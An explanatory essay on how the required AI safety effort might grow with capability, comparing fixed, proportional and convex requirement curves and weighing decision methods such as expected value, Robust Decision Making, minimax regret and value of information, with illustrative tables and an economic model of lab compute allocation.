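# AI safety strategies that hold up when nobody knows how fast safety requirements grow

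## Three ways the required safety effort can grow

AI safety is the work of keeping artificial intelligence systems from doing serious harm, either because people misuse them or because the systems act on goals their developers never intended. Developers and governments fund research into why models behave as they do, test models before release, monitor them in use, protect the model files from theft, and sometimes slow development down. This work takes money, computing power and skilled people that could otherwise go into making the systems more capable, so it matters how much safety work is enough and how that amount changes as the systems improve.

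Nobody knows how the required safety effort changes as AI models become more capable. The work that suffices for today's models might also suffice for far stronger ones, or the amount needed might keep growing. A *requirement curve* plots the cumulative safety effort needed to keep risk acceptable at each level of capability. A fixed requirement stops growing, a proportional one grows in step with capability, and a convex one grows faster than capability. A plan that works well under one of these curves can be wasteful or harmful under another.

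Owen Cotton-Barratt drew curves of this kind in *Safety tax functions* (2024) to reconcile two ways of talking about safety. Some people talk about "solving" alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend, as if it will eventually need no more investment. Others talk about a *safety tax*, meaning safety investment as a share of capability investment, as if that investment will always be needed. Each view can be right about some technologies.

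Cotton-Barratt calls the first sort of problem once-and-done. Error-correcting codes add redundant data to a message so that the receiver can correct errors caused by noise. Once engineers had these codes, they could reuse them with very little effort. Similarly, fire-resistant materials work for much larger buildings than their inventors had in mind. His example of an ongoing problem is computer security, because each advance in the infrastructure opens new routes of attack and defenders have to keep up. Most real cases are hybrids, including his own examples. Error-correcting codes always reduce efficiency slightly, and individual security holes often have clean fixes.

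### A worked example

The table gives the required effort R at capability C under three invented formulas, with today's capability set at 2. The safety tax is in brackets, assuming each unit of capability takes ten units of investment to build.

| Capability | Fixed: R = 4 | Proportional: R = 2C | Convex: R = C² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (today) | 4 (20%) | 4 (20%) | 4 (20%) |
| 4 | 4 (10%) | 8 (20%) | 16 (40%) |
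| 8 | 4 (5%) | 16 (20%) | 64 (80%) |

A developer who sticks to a 20 percent tax stays exactly safe enough on the proportional curve and spends more on safety than it needs to on the fixed curve. On the convex curve, it reaches C = 8 with 16 units of safety investment but needs 64. The cumulative tax on that curve also understates how much new safety investment is needed as capability grows. Going from C = 4 to C = 8 takes 40 units of new capability investment and 48 units of new safety investment, so more than half of all new spending has to go to safety.

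*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of a laboratory that initially puts 50 percent of its compute (the processing power of its chips) into capability research, 5 percent into safety research and 45 percent into serving customers. These illustrative figures give a safety tax of 10 percent (5 divided by 50). Compute in the model doubles every six months, so a constant 5 percent share provides twice as much safety compute after half a year. Safety effort therefore rises even when the tax is constant, but whether it rises fast enough depends on how the required effort grows.

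*Existential Risk and Growth* (Aschenbrenner, 2019) finds the same split in a model of a whole economy, where consumption C creates danger and safety goods H reduce it. The *hazard*, the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens given that none has happened yet, is a constant times C^ε × H^(−β). The exponent ε measures how strongly consumption raises the danger, and β how strongly safety goods lower it. Suppose society always gives the same fraction of its workers and scientists to safety, so that C and H grow together. The hazard then falls towards zero if ε is smaller than β, and grows without limit if ε is larger. It stays steady only if the two are exactly equal, which Aschenbrenner calls a "knife-edge" assumption and finds implicit in earlier work on catastrophes. His model is about consumption in general, and AI is only one of the dangers he has in mind, but it is still a useful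 warning about fixed-percentage rules, because there is no particular reason to expect the safety requirement to be proportional.

A developer would struggle to tell which curve it is on before moving up. All three formulas in the table agree at today's level, C = 2, so a developer who knows for certain that 4 units suffice there still doesn't know what the next row requires. A long record would help somewhat, since the formulas also disagree below today's level (at C = 1 they give 4, 2 and 1). But a requirement can climb as C² up to the present and then level off, which is how a once-and-done problem looks just before somebody solves it. Moving up slightly wouldn't help much either, because at C = 2.2 the formulas give 4, 4.4 and 4.84, and any realistic measurement error would hide the differences. Developers also can't observe the requirement itself, only what they spent and whether something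 went wrong. One that spent 6 units at C = 2 without an accident was either safe enough or lucky, and it doesn't know the shape of the curve in either case.

*Existential Risk and Growth Deep Dive 2*, a critical review of Aschenbrenner's model, points out that the exponents may change as technology matures, so even measuring them perfectly today would not solve this problem. Suppose that today's safety technology is weak, so that ε is now far larger than β, and that mature AI later makes safety work much more effective. An analyst who knew the present values exactly would wrongly conclude that catastrophe is inevitable. The analyst could just as easily make the opposite error.

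### What one more unit of effort buys

A requirement curve shows how much safety effort is enough, but not what happens to a developer who falls short. The value of extra effort depends on those consequences.

Suppose a developer reaches C = 4 with 5 units of safety effort, and that protection is all-or-nothing, so effort removes the danger if it meets the requirement and otherwise achieves nothing. The requirement is 4 units on the fixed curve, 8 on the proportional curve, and 16 on the convex curve. Adding a sixth unit would waste any resources it took, whichever curve is correct, because the developer already meets the fixed requirement and would still fall short of the other two.

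Now suppose instead that each unit removes 20 percent of whatever risk remains, and that the acceptable hazard is 0.1 percent per month. The requirement R is by definition the effort that brings the hazard down to that level, so a developer with S units faces a monthly hazard of 0.1 percent × 0.8^(S − R). At C = 4 that gives:

| Curve | Hazard with 5 units | Hazard with 6 units | Gain, in percentage points |
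|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed (R = 4) | 0.080% | 0.064% | 0.016 |
| Proportional (R = 8) | 0.195% | 0.156% | 0.039 |
| Convex (R = 16) | 1.164% | 0.931% | 0.233 |

Here the sixth unit helps on all three curves, but the size of the benefit varies by a factor of almost fifteen. Most of the benefit comes on the curve where the developer is furthest from safe, and even there the hazard stays more than nine times too high.

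The benefit of extra effort can also be positive but negligible. At C = 8 on the convex curve, the same developer still has 5 units but needs 64. The formula then gives a hazard so high that catastrophe follows almost at once, and cutting that hazard by a fifth makes no noticeable difference to anyone's chance of survival. Extra effort helps most when the danger is serious but the outcome is still uncertain.

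The gains in the table don't account for the money or delay that the sixth unit requires. If that is as bad as an extra 0.03 percentage points of monthly hazard, the unit is a net loss on the fixed curve and a net gain on the other two. A strategy is *sign-robust* if its net effect is positive under every requirement curve considered, whatever its size, and a *fragile bet* if its net effect is positive under some curves and negative under others. The size of the gross benefit still matters, because when it is small, a modest expense or delay is enough to make the net effect negative.

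The formal models mostly assume the gradual picture of protection. In Gan's model, safety research builds up a stock of knowledge that scales down every later hazard. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes that each unit of spending removes a constant share of the removable risk, and that no amount of spending removes the rest. Neither economist presents these assumptions as measurements. Jones's assumptions are awkward for requirement curves because they imply that no finite effort can meet some safety standards. His baseline has a 1 percent risk of extinction over roughly the next decade, half of it removable, so spending cannot bring the risk below 0.5 percent. A society that insists on 0.4 percent could meet that standard only by not creating the risk in the first place.

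Cotton-Barratt also replaces the sharp line between safe and unsafe with *risk contours*, each of which is the requirement curve for one level of tolerated risk. In the 20 percent example above, tolerating a tenth of the risk requires about ten more units at every capability level. If protection were all-or-nothing, the contours would lie on top of each other. He expects them to be close together where people understand a problem well and extra safety mostly means redundancy against accidents. He expects them to be spread out where people have little idea how hard the problem is, as may be true of AI safety. The gaps may narrow with experience, but only if it brings information that resolves the uncertainty.

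That last remark mixes two reasons for a gradual slope. One is that more effort actually reduces the risk, and the other is that nobody knows where the threshold is. In an earlier post for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Cotton-Barratt modelled the second reason for research problems that need solving only once. Each problem has a difficulty D, which is the amount of effort needed to solve it, and any smaller effort achieves nothing. If nobody can estimate D even to within an order of magnitude, he suggests spreading the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale from the lowest plausible value x to the highest plausible value y. The chance that z units of effort suffice is then log(z/x) / log(y/x), so each doubling of effort adds the same amount to the chance of success.

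Suppose the developer with 5 units at C = 4 now believes that the requirement could lie anywhere between 4 and 16. On this basis, five units suffice with a probability of 16 percent and six with a probability of 29 percent. The sixth unit, which made no difference on any of the three original curves, now raises the probability of meeting the requirement by 13 percentage points.

The gain comes entirely from the values in between. If the requirement can only be 4, 8 or 16, a sixth unit alone is useless even if the developer doesn't know which value is right, and it makes sense to add only three more units, eleven more, or none. Safety work is probably closer to the smooth case because it consists of many problems of different sizes, a situation Cotton-Barratt takes up next in *Areas of endeavour*. But as he had pointed out, a single unsolved problem can account for nearly all of the difficulty,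 and progress on the easier ones then helps very little.

### Why "convex" depends on the units

The table's distinction between proportional and convex requirements depends on how capability is measured. Switching units, such as from dollars to thousands of dollars of effort, doesn't change a requirement's shape, but a scale that stretches one end of the axis does. If a researcher counts capability in doublings, as one might for the length of task a model can complete, then 2, 4 and 8 become 1, 2 and 3. The proportional requirement of 4, 8 and 16 now doubles with every step and looks convex. If another researcher uses C² as the index of capability, the convex requirement becomes a straight line. Only the fixed requirement keeps its shape under every relabelling of the horizontal axis.

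Cotton-Barratt's remedy is to measure both axes by inputs, such as dollars or researcher-months. Each level of capability or safety is then the level one would expect from a given amount of work on it. "Proportional" means a constant safety tax, and "convex" means a rising one. On the logarithmic axes he uses, lines of constant tax are parallel diagonals, so the tax is rising wherever the curve is steeper than the diagonals.

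This makes the words precise, but as he admits, total investment combines the one-time cost of research with the running cost of applying it, so the graph depends on how much of each people do. The inputs required also change over time. If a new training method halves the cost of building a given system, the safety tax at that capability doubles, though the system is no more dangerous. If AI systems take over some of the safety research, the requirement in researcher-months falls. A claim that safety effort must grow "faster than capability" is therefore incomplete without units and a date.

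The three shapes also leave out some cases. In Aschenbrenner's formula, holding the hazard constant requires safety goods to grow as C^(ε/β). An exponent of 1 gives the proportional requirement, and an exponent of 2 gives the convex one in the table. Any exponent between 0 and 1 gives a requirement that keeps growing but falls steadily as a share of the total. A fixed requirement needs an exponent of 0, which in that model means that consumption creates no danger.

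The curve also depends on what people choose to build. The *Deep Dive* observes that a society could lower ε by shifting production towards safer technologies. A similar shift may be possible among the uses of a single AI system. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* proposes reserving expensive, specially safe agents for the fewer than 1 percent of tasks that carry catastrophic risk. If such an agent cost twenty times as much as an ordinary one and handled 1 percent of equally sized tasks, the total cost would rise by 19 percent. This approach depends on identifying the dangerous tasks correctly, since any assigned to an ordinary agent would get no extra protection.

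### A curve with a peak

Cotton-Barratt guesses that the safety tax for AI will peak when AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent, meaning somewhat beyond the best human thinkers but still far short of what the technology will eventually become. He expects the tax to fall after that, a pattern that matches none of the three simple shapes.

The argument behind this applies to any dangerous technology. A powerless technology needs hardly any safety work, so the tax starts low. At technological maturity, nothing important remains to be discovered about building the technology or making it safe, so the tax settles at the effort needed to operate it safely. In between, people need to maintain protections and also finish the research, so the tax is likely to be higher than at either end. This is a reason to expect a peak, but placing it at mild to moderate superintelligence is a separate judgement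 about AI in particular. He also thinks the landscape for AI is unusually dynamic, because specific advances in AI might change which trade-offs are available. One such change would be AI systems that can help greatly with safety before they are able to disempower humanity, which is the hope behind *AI for AI safety*.

The tax can fall while the requirement keeps rising. If R in the convex column bends after C = 8, the requirements might be 4, 16, 64, 96 and 128 at capabilities of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. At ten units of investment per unit of capability, the tax would then be 20, 40, 80, 60 and 40 percent. A planner who saw only the first three levels and assumed that the requirement would keep growing as the square of capability would have budgeted 1,024 units for the last one, eight times the actual requirement. On this view, a requirement may be convex for a while, but its early growth may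 still be a poor guide to later requirements.

This peak in required effort is easy to confuse with a peak in risk. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024), a later paper under the same title, shows that the hazard itself can rise and then fall as technology advances. In its illustrative model, better technology always makes the world more dangerous if policy stays the same, but the hazard falls because a richer society is willing to give up more consumption for safety. Risk can peak in this way while the effort needed for safety keeps growing.

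Cotton-Barratt thinks the shape of the safety tax matters mainly because developers have to coordinate to make the required investment. In the models behind *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, competitors split their spending between safety and performance, and whoever spends more on safety gives up some competitiveness. He thinks the height of the peak matters most. If the tax never exceeds 0.1 percent, meeting it should be fairly easy, but if safety at some point needs a thousand times as much investment as capability, meeting it would take very serious coordination. A sudden peak is harder to meet than a gradual one, particularly if capability arrives in jumps, because nearly all new work may have to go into safety for a while after each jump. How long the peak lasts and where the tax finally settles also matter, though he guesses they matter less.

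He acknowledges that this picture could be wrong in several ways. There could be more than one peak, as the technology passes through different regimes, or none above the final level, most likely if people finish the safety research before they finish learning how to build the systems efficiently. Neither capability nor safety is really a single number, and if a new technical approach displaces the old one, the running total may overstate the value of earlier safety investment.

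Timing is a further difficulty, since some safety work may only become possible once systems reach a certain level, and some takes years. A developer facing a steep requirement could therefore have the money but be unable to spend it usefully in advance. *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI* offers limited evidence on this. It classified several hundred research contributions and found that 64.4 percent needed either no model or none at the frontier, while for another 32.9 percent stronger models helped considerably but weren't essential. Under 3 percent depended on frontier systems, rising to 7.3 percent among the most-cited quarter. However, the count covers only completed research, so it could not include work that requires stronger systems than today's.

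## How to choose when the curve is unknown

Developers and governments have to commit money and people before they know whether the safety requirement is fixed, proportional or convex. The standard advice is to maximise *expected value*. A planner gives each shape a probability, uses those probabilities to weight how good each strategy's outcomes would be, and picks the strategy with the highest total. Insurers can do this because they have decades of claims data. Nobody has comparable data on the requirement curve, and two informed people could put very different probabilities on the three shapes without either making an obvious mistake.

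Analysts call this *deep uncertainty*, meaning that the parties to a decision don't know, or can't agree on, the right model or the probabilities. A planner can look for a strategy that works tolerably on every curve, or spend resources to learn more before choosing.

### Testing plans instead of predicting the future

Robust Decision Making (RDM) is a method for finding strategies that work across many possible futures. Robert Lempert and colleagues developed it at RAND, an American policy research institute that uses it for problems such as water supply, energy and coastal resilience. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes RDM as running the usual analysis backwards. Analysts start with a plan and look for the conditions under which it fails, instead of predicting the future and then finding the best plan for it.

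Their main example is a water agency in Southern California. Its 2005 plan relied on 75 percent more groundwater and 600 percent more recycled water, and did not account for climate change. The agency and the analysts began by agreeing on goals, options and uncertainties. They counted the plan as failing if its total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20 percent above the original best estimate.

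Next, the analysts simulated the plan under 200 sets of assumptions about the climate, the local economy and the agency's ability to carry it out. The plan failed in about 120 of them. The analysts then looked for what the failures had in common. Of six uncertain factors, three mattered, and only in combination: at least 10 percent less rain and snow, at least 3 percent less of it reaching the aquifers, and a larger-than-expected effect of climate change on imported water.

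Knowing this, the agency could revise the plan. Checking every five years whether demand was outrunning supply, and acting if the gap passed a set size, cut the failures to about 30. The last step was to compare trade-offs. Adding every available improvement at once removed nearly all the failures but was the hardest option to implement. The agency chose regular checks plus more recycling and more storage of water from wet years, which left 25 failures.

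Those 25 failures in 200 runs show how much of the range of assumptions the plan can't handle. They don't mean the plan has a 12.5 percent chance of failing, because nobody has claimed that each set of assumptions is equally likely.

RDM can also show that a conclusion depends on a single assumption. In 2007 the US Congress was debating whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. Two government bodies had calculated that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money. Both assumed that a future Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after an attack, which few people believed. The RAND analysts varied 17 factors, including this one, and found that the guarantee saved taxpayers money under almost any other assumption about compensation.

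Analysts also look for counterexamples to their own recommendations. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022), a philosophical study of robust decision making (RDM), describes a climate analysis by Robalino and Lempert that compared carbon taxes, technology subsidies and a combination of both over 1,611 simulated futures. To keep the work manageable, Robalino and Lempert varied only the five factors that mattered most. They then searched the wider set of possibilities for any that overturned the result.

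### What analysts have done with RDM for AI

Researchers have sometimes applied RDM to AI policy, but mostly to other questions. *Managing AI's Economic Future* (Sytsma, 2025) tested 81 packages of incentives and disincentives for automation across thousands of scenarios. All the best packages strongly encouraged firms to improve processes they had already automated. Whether policy should also encourage automating new tasks depended mainly on how hard those tasks were to automate and how quickly automation spread by itself. But Sytsma judged the packages by income growth and inequality, so the results have no bearing on how much safety effort AI needs.

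Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, argues more generally that prediction-based advice can undermine trust and lead to worse decisions when even experts are sure to be surprised. He argues that methods built for deep uncertainty could repair relations between experts, decision makers and the public. This is a reason to try RDM on transformative technologies, but it isn't a test of any AI safety strategy.

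A 2026 proposal comes closer by calling for an open-source model of AI governance that would generate tens of thousands of possible futures, including shocks such as a blockade of Taiwan, so that policy institutes could see where their plans fail. The proposal acknowledges that if many institutes adapt the same model, they may all miss the same things. It also acknowledges that the warning signs that should trigger a change of plan may arrive too late, because the people who see them first often have reasons to keep them secret.

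The AI Futures Project, the group behind the forecast *AI 2027*, uses a simpler method that needs no computer model. Its *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* challenges anyone with a policy proposal to write a plausible, concrete story in which the proposal makes the world better. The method proved useful when the group drafted a story of its own. It wanted the United States and China to agree to pause development, but noticed that much of the technology needed to verify such an agreement didn't exist yet, so it went back and added a crash programme to develop it.

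However, a single story can't show how many other futures would break the same plan. The group thinks anchoring on one scenario is perhaps the biggest risk of its method, since people tend to rate events as more likely after imagining them in detail. It recommends writing several scenarios with different starting points, which brings the method somewhat closer to RDM.

No published RDM analysis seems to have compared safety strategies across different requirement curves. The main obstacle is probably that nobody has a validated model of how safety effort affects the chance of an AI catastrophe, whereas a water agency understands its reservoirs and pipes fairly well. A poor model is less of a problem for RDM than for prediction, because analysts vary the doubtful parts, but they still can't find a failure that no version of the model contains.

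### Three rules and three answers

Even a good RDM analysis may leave the final choice open. Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, separates structuring a decision (listing the options, the possible states of the world and the consequences) from choosing an option. He finds that methods such as RDM mainly help with structuring and often have no discernible rule for choosing.

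The following table shows why the rule matters. Its payoffs are invented and give the net benefit of three strategies in arbitrary units.

| Strategy | Fixed | Proportional | Convex | Average | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off solution programme | 20 | 4 | −4 | 6.67 | −4 | 10 |
| Sustained safety spending | 8 | 12 | 2 | 7.33 | 2 | 12 |
| Information and governance capacity | 5 | 6 | 6 | 5.67 | 5 | 15 |

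The one-off programme is a large push to solve the problem for good. It does a lot of good if the solution keeps working, but net harm if the safety requirement soon outgrows it. Sustained spending does best when the requirement grows steadily. Capacity, meaning the ability to notice danger and respond to it, helps about equally on every curve here.

A planner who gives each curve a probability of one third picks sustained spending, which has the highest average, 7.33. A planner who follows *maximin* compares only the worst cases and picks capacity, because it never yields less than 5.

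*Minimax regret* means choosing the strategy whose largest regret is smallest, which here is the one-off programme. A strategy's regret on a given curve is the difference between its payoff and the best available payoff on that curve. The best available payoffs are 20, 12 and 6. The one-off programme has regrets of 0, 8 and 10, sustained spending has 12, 0 and 4, and capacity has 15, 6 and 0. Their largest regrets are therefore 10, 12 and 15 respectively.

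Minimax regret here favours the one-off programme, a fragile bet that can do net harm, over two sign-robust strategies that cannot. This is because regret counts a missed gain as heavily as a loss, and both alternatives miss a large gain if the requirement turns out to be fixed. The choice also depends heavily on the size of that gain. If the one-off programme yielded 17 on the fixed curve instead of 20, the largest regret of sustained spending would drop to 9, and the rule would favour sustained spending.

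Maximin has the opposite weakness. It ranks options only by their worst case, so it would favour capacity even if the one-off programme yielded 20,000 on the fixed curve.

Equal weights depend on how the planner divides up the possibilities, so they are not neutral. Suppose the planner splits "fixed" into "fixed at today's level" and "fixed at a somewhat higher level", with the same payoffs for both. Each of the four cases now has a probability of one quarter, and the one-off programme wins by 10 to 7.5, even though nothing about the world has changed.

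A planner can avoid some of these difficulties by asking which beliefs would support each choice. With these payoffs, the one-off programme has the highest expected value whenever the fixed curve has a probability above 40 percent, however the rest is divided. The same is true of sustained spending when the proportional curve is above 60 percent, and of capacity when the convex curve is above 60 percent. Two advisers who put the fixed curve at 45 and 80 percent can therefore agree on the one-off programme without settling their disagreement. Equal probabilities meet none of these thresholds, so small changes to them can change the best choice.

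The planner can also look for a better strategy, as the water agency did. Suppose half the budget buys half the benefit. Splitting the money between the one-off programme and capacity then yields 12.5, 5 and 1, which is positive on every curve. The largest regret is 7.5, lower than for any of the original strategies. The assumption might well be wrong, because a half-funded programme could produce no solution at all.

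### What knowing the curve would be worth

Instead of choosing now, the planner could try to find out which curve is correct. The *value of information* is the expected gain from learning something before choosing, compared with choosing now. If p(s) is the probability of curve s, and u(a, s) is the net benefit of strategy a on that curve, the value of learning the curve with certainty is:

Σ p(s) × maxₐ u(a, s) − maxₐ Σ p(s) × u(a, s)

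The first part is the average payoff if the planner learns the curve and then picks the best strategy for it. With equal probabilities, that is (20 + 12 + 6) / 3 = 12.67. The second part is the best average without learning the curve, which is 7.33 from sustained spending. Perfect knowledge of the curve is therefore worth 5.33.

A much cruder test, which shows only whether the requirement is fixed, would have three quarters of the value of perfect knowledge. One time in three, the test shows that the requirement is fixed, and the planner chooses the one-off programme and gets 20. Otherwise, the proportional and convex curves remain equally likely. Sustained spending then averages 7, capacity 6 and the one-off programme 0, so the planner chooses sustained spending. The overall average is (20 + 7 + 7) / 3 = 11.33, so the test is worth 11.33 − 7.33 = 4.

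The most useful test here shows the planner whether to make the large bet. Other crude tests are worth less. A test that only separates "convex" from "not convex" is worth 2.67, and one that only separates "proportional" from "not proportional" is worth 2.

Another advantage of a crude test is that it is usually easier to defend a probability for a broad category than for a narrow one. But each category contains a mixture of outcomes, as Helgeson points out about simple divisions of this kind. In the table, "not fixed" covers payoffs of both 12 and 2 for sustained spending.

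These values depend on the planner's starting beliefs. If the convex curve has a probability of 80 percent and the others have 10 percent each, perfect knowledge is worth only 2.1, because the planner would probably choose capacity anyway. Information that can't change the decision is worth nothing. The planner also has to subtract the cost of the test and any losses from delay. The calculation assumes that the test is right, but real tests can be wrong.

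A planner can see some of the benefit without using probabilities. With the fixed-or-not test, a planner who follows minimax regret would choose the one-off programme after "fixed" and sustained spending after "not fixed", which lowers the largest possible regret from 10 to 4. A planner who follows maximin gains much less. The guaranteed payoff rises only from 5 to 6, because the convex curve remains possible and no strategy can do better than 6 under it.

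### Does robustness need probabilities after all?

RDM researchers often recommend *robust satisficing*, which means choosing a strategy that does well enough across the widest range of possibilities. Mogensen and Thorstad examine whether this rule is a real alternative to maximizing expected value or depends on the probabilities it is meant to avoid.

They use the philosopher John Broome to represent the opposing view. Broome accepts that the evidence on climate change doesn't settle all the probabilities, but he still thinks policymakers should make their best estimates and maximise expected value. The objection is that the best strategy on one estimate may be terrible on another that the evidence also permits. In the invented table, a planner who puts 45 percent on the fixed curve would choose the one-off programme. But an equally defensible estimate might put 80 percent on the convex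 curve and 10 percent on each of the others, which would give the same programme an expected payoff of −0.8.

A natural response is to work with the whole set of defensible estimates. Philosophers sometimes picture this set as a committee in which each member holds one estimate. But many of the standard rules for such committees give too much power to a few members. One rule permits any strategy that at least one member ranks best, so a broad enough committee would permit all three strategies in the table. Another judges each strategy by its lowest expected payoff, so the member most pessimistic about a strategy determines its rating. Robustness is appealing because it seems to take account of how many members approve of a strategy.

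Counting the divisions that favour each strategy requires a measure of size, because there are infinitely many ways to divide 100 percent probability among three curves. If the planner treats all the divisions evenly, sustained spending has the highest expected value on 41 percent of them, the one-off programme on 39 percent and capacity on 20 percent. A different measure could easily put the one-off programme ahead. If the planner also treats the even measure as a probability, averaging over all the divisions gives each curve exactly one third, so a planner who refused to name any probabilities ends up with equal weights.

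Mogensen and Thorstad credit the general form of this argument to the statistician Leonard Savage. Anyone who assigns each estimate a probability of being correct can average the estimates into a single probability for each event.

Savage's argument assumes that one member of the committee has the correct estimate. A possible reply is that no member does, because the evidence is too incomplete to justify any precise probability. The right attitude would then be the imprecise one that the whole committee represents, and a measure of how many members approve would not be a probability that any of them is right.

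But this reply is awkward for RDM researchers, who often describe probabilities as "unknown", as if there were a correct one to find. It also fails when analysts count futures instead of estimates, as they usually do, because only one future will happen. An early version of the robustness rule, which counts acceptable outcomes, is mathematically equivalent to giving every outcome equal probability and scoring it 1 if it is acceptable and 0 if not. Sytsma explicitly defines robustness as the probability of achieving the desired outcomes across scenarios.

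The objection seems right about any claim that one strategy is better *because* it succeeds in more simulated futures, but it doesn't apply to everything RDM does. Analysts don't need to weight the futures to find the three conditions that together make a water plan fail. If a revised plan succeeds in every future where the old one did, and in some others too, it is more reliable whatever probabilities the futures have. Weights become necessary when each plan succeeds in some futures where the other fails.

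### Why settle for good enough?

Even if counting estimates makes sense, that doesn't explain why a strategy need only be satisfactory. A planner could instead choose the strategy that is *best* on the largest share of estimates, a rule known as the domain criterion. On the even measure above, that would be sustained spending, which is best on 41 percent of them.

Mogensen and Thorstad defend satisficing by comparing it to a voting system in which each estimate is a voter. The domain criterion gives each estimate one vote, for the strategy that does best under it, while robust satisficing lets each estimate vote for every strategy that is acceptable under it. Single-choice voting can split a majority between similar options. Suppose 60 percent of voters prefer a combined tax and subsidy to a tax alone. If the ballot lists two versions of the combination, its supporters may split evenly between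 them, and the tax wins with 40 percent. Sustained spending could lose its narrow lead in the same way if somebody listed two slightly different versions of it. Robust satisficing avoids this problem because an estimate can vote for both versions.

This defence works only if "acceptable" means meeting a fixed standard. RDM researchers usually define it by low regret, which depends on the other strategies on the list. For instance, the invented table could also include an emergency plan that yields −10, 0 and 9 on the three curves. The best payoff on the convex curve would then rise from 6 to 9, which would raise the largest regret of the one-off programme from 10 to 13. Minimax regret would now favour sustained spending, whose largest regret is 12. The emergency plan has a largest regret of 30, so no planner following the rule would choose it, but adding it changes the choice between the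 other strategies.

Lempert and colleagues defended regret in 2003, arguing that decision makers want strategies that won't look foolish in retrospect compared with the alternatives. Mogensen and Thorstad think that avoiding the voting problem matters much more. They add that regret is poorly suited to catastrophes. If runaway warming made the Earth uninhabitable and nobody could have prevented it, every available policy would have zero regret despite the catastrophe.

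For AI safety, this is a good argument for a fixed standard such as a maximum acceptable hazard, which requirement curves already use. But in the invented table, the choice of standard determines which strategy wins. If a payoff of 5 is good enough, capacity is the only strategy that passes on all three curves. If the standard is 7, sustained spending passes on two curves, the one-off programme on one and capacity on none. If it is 15, only the one-off programme passes on any curve. A planner who chooses the standard after seeing the payoffs can therefore justify almost any strategy.

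Mogensen and Thorstad are cautious about their own defence. Approval voting may be better than single-choice voting, but other voting systems need no standard of acceptability, and one of those might be better still. They also doubt that experience can settle the matter soon, because nobody has yet seen the long-run results of decisions made with these methods. They do answer the worry that satisficing would let a planner pick a strategy when a clearly better one is available. The planner can require a strategy to be good enough, then use other grounds to choose among those that pass.

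### When plain expected value is enough

RDM's developers accept that maximising expected value is the right approach when the risks are well defined. For example, an AI company deciding how many spare servers to keep can use past failure rates and has little need for RDM.

Expected value can also be enough when advisers dispute the probabilities, if every defensible estimate leads to the same choice. If all the advisers put the probability of the convex curve above 60 percent, they can choose capacity from the invented table without agreeing on an exact figure. RDM also adds little when there are few options to compare or revise.

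Expected value also accounts for disasters. If failure of the one-off programme on the convex curve would be a catastrophe, −4 is too high a payoff. Replacing it with −40 lowers the programme's equal-weight average from 6.67 to −5.33. Some objections to expected value apply only when the payoffs understate how bad the worst outcome would be.

The choice is hard when defensible estimates favour different strategies and choosing wrongly would lead to large losses. Broome's advice still gives an answer, but that answer may depend on a difference of a few percentage points that nobody can justify. In the invented table, raising the probability of the fixed curve from 33 to 37 percent, with the rest split equally, changes the choice from sustained spending to the one-off programme. It makes sense to look first for a mixed or adjustable strategy, or for a test that would settle the choice. If neither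 is available, the planner has to pick a rule, and should say which one and why.

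## Safety research and the compute reserved for it

If the safety requirement is convex, developers will need the results of more safety research, and if it is fixed, they lose only the resources they put into it. More research therefore looks like a safe choice when nobody knows how the requirement grows, but those resources have to come from other uses. A laboratory can take compute from its customers, who then get less service, or from capability research. Taking it from capability research delays stronger models and changes how long the world lives with each one, and the delay can raise or lower risk.

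*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models both effects. It is a preprint by a single author, an economist at Texas A&M University. Its main numbers come from the AI Futures Project's judgments about a worked example, not from data, so they should not be read as forecasts. Gan discloses using Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the simulation code and edit the draft, and takes responsibility for the result.

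### One laboratory, three uses of compute

The model covers a laboratory's takeoff period, which starts with an AI that fully automates software engineering and ends with one that dominates the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Capability F rises from 0 to 1 over this period. At *full speed*, the laboratory keeps the earlier split of compute (50 percent for capability research, 5 percent for safety and 45 percent for customers), and its total compute still doubles every six months.

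Capability research speeds up with the square root of its compute, so halving its share slows it to 71 percent of its former pace. Stronger models also speed up research, by a factor of ten at the end.

Safety research adds to the stock of *safety knowledge*, S. If s is the share of compute in safety research, then:

growth of S per month = σ × y(s), where y(s) = ½ + ½ × √(s / 5%)

Here σ is *safety productivity*, the protection that a month of research produces when safety gets its usual 5 percent share of compute. Half of the learning needs no dedicated compute, because the laboratory learns by studying models already in use. The other half depends on dedicated compute, with diminishing returns. Compared with the 5 percent share, a 25 percent share makes learning 1.6 times as fast, and putting all compute into safety makes it only 2.7 times as fast.

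The monthly hazard is:

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × pace] × exp(−S)

The *state hazard* h(F) is the danger of having a model of capability F in the world for a month. The *step hazard* k(F) is the danger of each advance to a stronger model, however long the advance takes. Safety knowledge, S, reduces both by the same factor. At the end of the full-speed path, the hazard without safety knowledge would be 5.6 a month, half of it state hazard. S is 1.55 by then, which divides the hazard by 4.7 and leaves 1.2 a month.

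In Gan's model, the takeoff period lasts 18 months at full speed and has a 75 percent probability of ending in an irreversible loss of human control. Three quarters of the hazard falls in the upper half of the capability range, which the laboratory crosses in the last three months. To set σ, the rate at which safety research reduces later hazard, Gan used the AI Futures Project's judgment that a strict regime of independent risk assessment would cut the probability to 40 percent, and treated that regime as a 12-month pause at the start. To achieve that reduction, each month of the extra year of research has to remove 8.3 percent of all later hazard. Nobody has measured this rate, and Gan acknowledges that the choice makes safety research productive.

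The 75 percent is also high compared with other estimates. Gan cites the forecasting group Samotsvety's estimate of a 25 percent chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent.

### The requirement curve inside the model

Gan's hazard formula implies a requirement curve, though Gan doesn't discuss one. To keep the state hazard, h(F) × exp(−S), from exceeding a limit c, a regulator needs S to be at least ln[h(F)/c]. If h is constant, the required stock of knowledge is fixed. If h grows exponentially with capability, its logarithm grows linearly, and so does the requirement. If h grows faster than exponentially, the requirement is convex.

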